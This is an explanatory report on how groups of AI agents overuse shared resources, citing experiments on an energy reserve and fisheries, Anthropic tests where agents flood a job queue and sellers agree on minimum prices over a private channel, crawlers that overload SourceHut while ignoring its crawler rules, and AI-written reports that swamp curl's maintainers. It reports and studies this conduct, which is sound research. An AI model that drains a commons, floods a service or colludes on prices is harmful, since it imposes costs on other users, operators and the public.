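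### Four copies and one energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested when agents begin to overdraw a resource. Their July 2026 experiment has four "prosumers", who both produce and use electricity. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, but can choose to do without 3 kWh of that. It can store the surplus in its own battery or add it to a shared reserve.

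An agent that stores its whole surplus still lacks 2.75 kWh each night, so the four together lack 11 kWh, which they can request from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every agent receives the same fraction of its request and must buy the rest from the grid at a high price.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full, and refills by the same logistic formula as the cod stock, fastest when half full. Heavy use gradually reduces its capacity. The four main conditions differed only in the refill rate. Peak replacement, the most the reserve can regain in a round, was above the group's shortfall of 11 kWh in one condition, equal to it in another, and below it in the other two.

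The prompt instructs each agent to keep its own electricity service running for as long as the run lasts. Agents are also told that four prosumers share the reserve and that drawing it down heavily will lower its future capacity for everyone. The prompt contains no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. Agents see how full the reserve is and how much inflow to expect, but not what the others store, contribute or request. They cannot communicate, and they do not know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

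In each run, all four agents were copies of one model: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or xAI's Grok-4.3. The table gives the average "reserve gap" over ten runs. The gap is how far the reserve was below half full at the end of each round, as a fraction of the half-full level, averaged over all 24 rounds. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below half full and 1 if the reserve is always empty.

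| Peak replacement (kWh) | Shortfall ÷ peak | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 | 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve at or very near the safe level when the shortfall did not exceed peak replacement, and overdrew it when the shortfall was larger. At the higher level of scarcity, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak replacement (1.04 for GPT, 1.11 for Grok and 1.48 for Gemini). The reserve ran practically dry in 29 of the 30 runs.

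The agents could have avoided this by each giving up a little energy. At the higher level of scarcity, the group's shortfall exceeds peak replacement by 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh per agent. If each agent had given up 0.46 kWh of the 3 kWh it could spare, inflow and withdrawals would have roughly balanced. GPT's copies came close to this balance, with requests totalling about 9.5 kWh a round.

When the experimenters sped up replenishment but raised the shortfall to keep the ratio at 1.2, the gaps grew to between 0.63 and 0.72, so slow replenishment alone does not explain the failure. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102.

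### Impatience or habit

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether self-interest alone would have drained the reserve. Both count each kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and each kWh forgone as a loss of 0.5.

- In the planner benchmark, one planner chooses a common policy for all four agents to minimise the group's losses.
- In the open-access benchmark, each agent minimises only its own losses, given what the others do.

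The results depend on how much weight future rounds get. At a weight of 0.95, each round counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, so a loss about 14 rounds away counts half as much as one now. With this weight, both benchmarks preserve the reserve in all four main conditions. Each agent would lose about 0.23 a round by sharing the necessary savings, but at least 1.4 if the reserve were empty. This helps explain why even selfish agents would limit what they draw.

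At a weight of 0.90, a loss six or seven rounds away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The planner still preserves the reserve, but under open access the gaps are 0.356 and 0.582 at the two levels of scarcity, close to Grok's. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers. They argue that self-interest alone would not have emptied the reserve, because selfish agents who cared enough about later rounds would have kept it.

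The search for the open-access result does not prove that every far-sighted selfish agent would hold back. It considered only policies that stay the same throughout, and it stopped once it could find no change of policy that improved an agent's outcome by more than about 5 per cent.

Agents also had to guess how long the run would last. An agent that values all rounds equally, but thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, would also use a weight of 0.90. It would expect about ten rounds instead of the actual 24, so it could drain the reserve without being impatient.

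The experiment's published rules allow a simpler description of Grok's behaviour. If every agent stores its whole surplus in its own battery and requests everything it still lacks, rather than going without any of it, the gap is zero in the first two conditions and about 0.36 and 0.58 in the other two. Grok's gaps were 0, 0, 0.355 and 0.576. Under the same assumptions, the reserve runs out in round 14 at the higher level of scarcity, and Grok's ran out in round 14.3 on average.

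An impatient optimiser would therefore be hard to tell from an agent that never considers the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise say they cannot distinguish limited planning from a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or from a failure to coordinate. The calculation also suggests that Grok's good results in the first two conditions were not a sign of restraint, because the same habit is harmless when replacement is high enough.

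This makes the experiment a close match for group overoptimisation. At the higher level of scarcity, three agents that each draw their usual 2.75 kWh take a total of 8.25 kWh, which is within peak replacement, but a fourth raises the total to 11 kWh, which exceeds it. Each agent's own service also hid the damage for a long time. Between 93 and 99 per cent of grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

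This case only partly meets the condition about metrics, though, because the agents could see the reserve shrinking and had received a warning about heavy use. Unlike the scientists in Newfoundland, they had an accurate measure of the stock but did too little in response.

### Do collective instructions help?

The prosumers each had a private goal. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents told to serve the group. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, described a strategy for a game and then turned the description into a program. Half the prompts called for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half called for a selfish one.

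The programs then played without any further use of the models, which made groups of 4, 16, 64 and even 256 affordable. It also means that a developer could read a program before letting it act. Each program knew only how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, not which ones. They played three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, a contribution costs 1. The game doubles all contributions and shares the result equally.
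- In the collective risk game, at least half the group has to contribute in a round for everyone to receive a benefit of 2.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource such as a forest, and an intensive harvest takes twice as much as a restrained one.

The common-pool game has a threshold like the one in group overoptimisation. Its formulas imply that the resource eventually dies out if a third or more of the players harvest intensively in every round, which means 22 or more players in a group of 64.

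An earlier version of the paper tested six models and found that, in groups made up entirely of collective programs, only Claude's achieved the best outcome in the common-pool game at every group size. Some models did poorly even when instructed to serve the group. This supports the part of Manheim's warning that a shared goal does not guarantee success, but it does not show that sharing a goal led to worse results than selfishness would have.

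The programs show one way that agents with a shared goal could get stuck. In the public goods game, GPT's most typical collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the round before. If everyone runs it, a group of any size contributes throughout. But if contributions fall below half once, every copy stops and none starts again. The copies are then in a bad equilibrium, like the seven teachers who each see no point in stopping alone. Gemini's typical program can escape because it has a 50% chance of contributing again after a bad round.

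### Imitation in larger groups

Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when users copy whatever works for others. Each of 512 users has an assistant that runs one of the three models with either collective or selfish instructions. After several games, a user compares results with another user chosen at random and is more likely to copy that user's choice if it earned more.

The table gives the results when each assistant played 16 games between updates. Playing only four made little difference. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

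| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate in all three games and welfare was low. In the collective risk game, welfare was 23 per cent, slightly less than the 24 per cent that a group would earn if nobody ever contributed.

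In small groups, some collective users happen to play mostly with one another and earn enough for others to copy them. Almost all groups of 64 contain a similar mix, so selfish users nearly always earn more than the collective users in their group. The incentive to contribute is also weaker in larger groups, because a contributor to the public good gets back half of each contribution in a group of four but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

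As with the simulated laboratories, better information would not resolve this conflict of interest. Willis and colleagues present the result as a guide to where imitation leads, not as a forecast for any real group of users.

### Predicting one's own copies

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use a shared resource more sensibly if they first work out what the others will do. The experiment used GovSim with five copies of a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It shows how much the outcome depends on the way agents reason when they cannot talk. Because the agents could not communicate in any of the groups, it does not measure how much worse groups do without communication.

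Yuan and colleagues report how long the pool lasted as a percentage, apparently the average share of the 12 rounds. Agents that simply reasoned about the situation and acted scored 26.5 per cent, or about three rounds. Three methods that made agents predict one another scored 16.4, 32.2 and 46.5 per cent. In GovSim's pollution scenario, groups using the worst of these three methods took all 100 units in the first round of every one of the 50 games.

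Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that predicts the others will harvest has a reason to harvest first. Since all five agents are copies of one another, they all decide to do so, and the prediction comes true.

The best method, which the researchers devised, achieved 85.2 per cent survival. Each agent had a public label, from A0 to A4. It worked out how the whole group should divide the resource and took the share for its own label, without predicting what the others would do. Hiding the others' past actions lowered survival only to 81.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

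As in the earlier example of five agents who each do the whole job, agents that expected an equal split did not need to watch one another. But knowing how many agents there were was not enough. When Yuan and colleagues removed the step in which agents considered whether their shares overlapped, survival dropped to 58.1 per cent. The researchers think the agents then divided the whole pool instead of only the amount it could replenish.

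In a simpler task, two copies had to collect eight targets without colliding. Prediction raised their success rate from 41 to 73 per cent when they had to choose different targets, but lowered it from 97 to 87 per cent when they had to choose the same one. If the copies choose at random with the same probabilities, some collisions are unavoidable. They pick different targets on the first step at most seven times in eight, and clear all eight targets in the minimum of four steps at most 27 per cent of the time. Labels that lead the copies to different choices remove this limit.

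### Laws that agents write for themselves

In Rehm's study, AI agents made their own rules, as Ostrom's fishers had. After each harvest, the five agents discussed the fishery and could propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested every proposal on a copy of the fishery and showed the agents the results. A law that won a majority vote took effect automatically and stayed in force. Laws could cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel them.

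The five agents needed 35 units a round between them. In the two harder versions of the game, the lake's capacity shrank over time. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents do not count as starving.

| Sustainable catch by the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It did little when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the final catch could support exactly four agents at seven units each, so the group needed either savings or fewer members.

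Agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it. Laws whose preview named the members they would expel made up 17 per cent of all proposals, and fewer than 2 per cent of these passed.

Rehm then took one expulsion law from a run and put different versions of it to a vote. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of those who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their written reasons, so its higher support was not simply due to voters overlooking the expulsion. In another test, when fish were scarcest, agents given a sentence about duty to the community accepted their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for agents given a sentence about self-interest.

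In the harshest version, letting the agents reason for longer raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and every successful group saved itself by expelling members. Giving the group a starting fund of 100 units raised survival by the same amount, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money. Letting one agent impose laws without a vote raised survival to only 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

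In this version, agents proposed laws that could have saved the group but rejected most of them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Once there is too little for everyone, even an accurate account of the resource does not determine who will bear the loss.

### Wording and choice of model

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied only the prompt's description of how GovSim agents regarded one another. Groups of three generally preserved the resource better when the prompt described their relations as fully positive rather than fully negative, and in 10 of 12 comparisons the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But groups with positive relations did not always do better than groups whose prompt left relations out, and even describing relations as neutral changed the results.

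Willis and colleagues found that, in the common-pool game, prompts using the word "collective" produced strategies more like the selfish ones than like those produced by "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". This was true of all three models. A group's failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how the same model would act under another.

The choice of models also limits these results. Most of the experiments used small or cheap models, often with little reasoning effort, and stronger models may plan further ahead. But more reasoning does not reliably help. It raised survival in Rehm's harshest fishery but improved only one of the three models in the energy experiment. In Borah's game among equals, the only model that failed was o4-mini, a reasoning model.

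The games are much simpler than most real systems. Even the energy reserve, which wears out like a battery, refills like a fish population. Its designers warn against applying the results directly to real power networks.

Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model. This resembles a company running many copies of the same agent, but a public service would receive requests from different models working for different people. Those models might be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, but they would not be fully independent, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. A shared label or convention that lets copies divide a resource might also fail among agents that reason differently.

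## AI agents that overload queues, websites and reviewers

A service that answers requests is also a shared resource, but it can recover as soon as the requests stop, while an overfished stock needs years. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

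### Why polling pays for one agent

Suppose a system can do 100 units of work a second. Answering a request takes one unit, whether or not the system accepts the job, and running a job takes 50. Ten agents always have jobs waiting, and each agent's share of the jobs that run is proportional to how often it sends requests. Slow agents send one request a second and fast agents send 30.

| Fast agents | Requests per second | Jobs run per minute | Jobs per fast agent | Jobs per slow agent |
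|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 108 | – | 10.8 |
| 1 | 39 | 73 | 56 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 68 | 38 | 17 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 97 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent to speed up gets five times as many jobs as before, although the system runs a third fewer in total. The second and third agents also gain by speeding up. When a fourth speeds up, answering requests takes up all the system's capacity and no jobs run.

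No agent in this example could stop the system alone. Asking more often gets an agent more jobs until the total number of requests passes the threshold, after which asking more often no longer helps. Each agent can see that its own jobs have stopped running. But if all ten are asking at the fast rate, seven have to slow down before any job runs, and no agent gains by being the first, so the problem is partly a conflict of interest.

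Anthropic's experiment may not have worked like this. Anthropic does not say how many agents or runs there were, or how long the runs lasted, and it gives no results for agents that could coordinate. A single program polling 30 times a second would make 2.4 million requests in 22 hours, while 50 programs at that rate would take less than half an hour.

It also does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted. If the limit was close to 117, the agents wasted many requests but lost few jobs. If it was in the thousands, they caused something like the internet's congestion collapse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can flood a queue, but it does not establish that they crossed a threshold.

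### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic presents the flooded queue as one result of agents behaving alike. Copies of a model with similar instructions and tools often make the same choice even when they have countless options. In one test, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

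When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. If copies of an agent also choose the same high polling rate, few agents will poll moderately enough to keep the total load down.

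Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and run on different models. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation, but it reports no human comparison group for these tests.

### Larger teams and a shared forum

Agents that depend on one another's work can also overload the process for combining it. Anthropic gave teams of agents 12 hours to build a web-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to merge.

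When teams grew from 10 agents to 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their pull requests. In teams of 80, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents whose changes might conflict rises from 45 in a team of 10 to 3,160 in a team of 80, so conflicts can increase much faster than team size.

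Newer models merged most of their pull requests even in teams of 80. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding one another's files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with extensive work on shared files. But all the teams produced bad games, which ran too fast for people and had baffling controls. Merged code was therefore a poor measure of progress towards a playable game, the goal that the agents in each team shared. The results show a decline with team size but no threshold.

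Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules could prevent failures like the flooded queue, depending on the agents' instructions and motives and how readily the model cooperates. The game teams already had a forum, but the older models still failed. A forum seemed to work better for 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They specialised, reviewed one another's findings and kept discovering flaws at a steady rate. Their task was easier to share, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

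Agents can also use a communication channel to cooperate against other people. In a pricing game, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that agree to poll a queue slowly would also be tempted to break the agreement, as hedge funds would be if they agreed to reduce leverage. The system's operator could remove this temptation by giving each job a place in line, so that polling again would not move it forward.

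### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025), the founder of the software project host SourceHut, blamed dozens of brief outages a week on crawlers that collect web pages to train language models. The crawlers requested every page of every project's history, including pages that take the server a lot of work to produce, and ignored the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone. Dealing with them took between 20 and 100 per cent of his working time each week and delayed important projects by weeks or months.

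Ryabitsev-Prime, who works on the Linux kernel's servers at kernel.org, confirmed that fighting bots took up much of the working day there too. In another post, Ryabitsev-Prime listed "overscraping" alongside overfishing and overgrazing.

The outages show that demand exceeded what SourceHut's servers could handle, although DeVault gives no figures for demand or capacity. It is less clear whether it took more than one crawler to cause them. The requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, each of which made at most one request in any period that SourceHut measured. But one company can use thousands of addresses, so the number of agents can't be worked out from the number of addresses.

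Willis and colleagues describe such outages as accidents that happened when crawlers competed for training data. DeVault thinks the crawlers deliberately imitated ordinary visitors and adapted to his defences. If he is right, their operators knew the crawlers were unwelcome, and the case is closer to the tragedy of the commons than to a failure of information. Either way, the operators did not share SourceHut's goal of serving programmers. A crawler can collect more pages while other people find it harder to load them.

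In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) reported that crawlers were still causing outages. It also complained that projects written mostly by AI tended to run wasteful automated tests and save changes very often before their owners abandoned them.

### More security reports than curl can check

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, are flooded with reports from people who mostly want to help. In 2019, the project started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. Of the first 477 reports, 15 per cent described real vulnerabilities, 19 per cent described ordinary bugs, and the rest described neither.

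The share of reports to curl's bug bounty that were confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5 per cent in 2025. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, lead developer Stenberg blamed this partly on "AI slop", AI-written reports of problems that did not exist. By the middle of that year, he had classed about a fifth of submissions as slop, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who sent many others. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to invent problems.

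The false reports almost disappeared, but the total kept rising. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months (Stenberg, weekly e-mail, 18 May 2026). By October, about ten were arriving each day (Stenberg, e-mail, 24 October 2026). The end of the bounty may not fully explain the better quality, because AI tools were also improving.

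curl has not measured how many reports it can handle, but Stenberg's figures allow a rough estimate. In 2025, he said that the other six members of the security team might have only three hours a week each for curl. If he adds 40 hours himself, the team has 58. At the low end of his estimates, a report takes three people half an hour each, so the team could check about 39 reports a week. The two reports a week that arrived in 2025 were well within this limit. At ten a day, the backlog would grow by about 31 every week.

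The true limit is probably lower, because accurate reports take longer to check. Stenberg (2026) estimates hours to days for each issue in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. People who run the same AI tools also find the same flaws, so the team has to sort out detailed duplicate reports.

The team seems to have reached its limit. In June, Stenberg apologised for not merging more of the other changes waiting for review. In July, curl temporarily suspended vulnerability reporting to relieve the team, according to the security company AISLE (2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers were overloaded.

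Many reporters share curl's goal of secure software, and confirmed vulnerabilities used to be a reasonable metric for it. But Stenberg says that many of the newer reports describe combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Treating these as security flaws takes work without making anyone safer. The metric has become a weaker guide as reports have multiplied, which fits group overoptimisation. There is no evidence that curl has become less secure, though, and the reports have led to many real fixes, so its security may still be improving despite the growing workload.

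### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

A company can measure such a burden more precisely because it records who wrote and checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

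| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, but because the total had grown, the number that received one rose by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on roughly three a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

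The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, though it should have risen if overloaded reviewers were letting many more faulty changes through. Developers were also not unusually busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. The merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These results count against a simple account in which overload made the code much worse.

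Merge rates and reversals are also weak measures of quality. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay high even when the code is poor. Reversals miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

Delays increased for a time. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first draft to decision. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip full human review, rather than by speeding that review up.

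The burden on reviewers therefore grew, but He and colleagues did not identify a threshold. Developers and reviewers worked for the same company and broadly shared its goal. The official metric recorded the extra output but not the thinner review, so this case partly meets the condition about metrics. Some of the measured progress was real, though. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

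Studies of other projects had mixed results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects were merging a falling share of agent-written pull requests without review, and the typical project merged almost none this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, which suggests they were paying less attention.

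### What the remedies cost legitimate users

A rate limit works only if an operator can tell who is making the requests. If 36,000 addresses each load one page an hour, a site receives ten requests a second, even though each address seems less active than an ordinary reader. Stricter defences can also block real people, as SourceHut's sometimes did.

curl can count contributions by account, and in October it limited each contributor to two open pull requests. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so an experienced volunteer with three good fixes has to wait. As in Manheim's Model 1.1, the total can still grow as more contributors join.

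Fees discourage people who send many requests of little value. SourceHut began charging for its automatic testing service around 2021, after people used it to mine cryptocurrency. To avoid excluding users who cannot afford to pay, it lets people choose a price and gives some of them free service.

A site can also require computing time from its visitors. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) explains that SourceHut put a program called Anubis in front of parts of its site in 2025. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle, which takes little computing time for a reader but adds up for a crawler that loads millions of pages. It causes the most trouble for people with slow devices or browsers that do not run scripts.

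curl decided against an entry fee for reports. Stenberg expected international payments and refunds to create more work, and feared losing people who had found real flaws. Refunding the fee for accurate reports would be fairer to them, but it would do little about the current flood, which consists mostly of accurate reports.

Identity checks have worked poorly for curl. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and a form that asked whether they had used AI got honest answers for only three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Some projects require a good record. After receiving more than 30 false AI-written reports over one holiday period, Node.js raised the reputation score that reporters need, according to the blog post *OpenSourceShit Part 1*. Such a requirement can shut out a newcomer who has found something serious. It also would not have helped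 the company that He and colleagues studied, where everyone already knew who the developers were.

Closing the channel stops the flow most reliably, but it can harm people who never used the channel. If curl refused all AI-assisted reports, its users would remain exposed to flaws that somebody had already found. Stenberg (2026) rejects that option for this reason in *ignore the slop*. SourceHut has gone further and banned new AI-assisted code and other content from 10 September 2026, mainly on political and ethical grounds. It relies on users to be honest about using AI, so the ban mostly affects those who admit it and have to move their projects elsewhere.

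In October, curl decided that from the 26th people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help to assess and fix them. These flaws made up more than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them.
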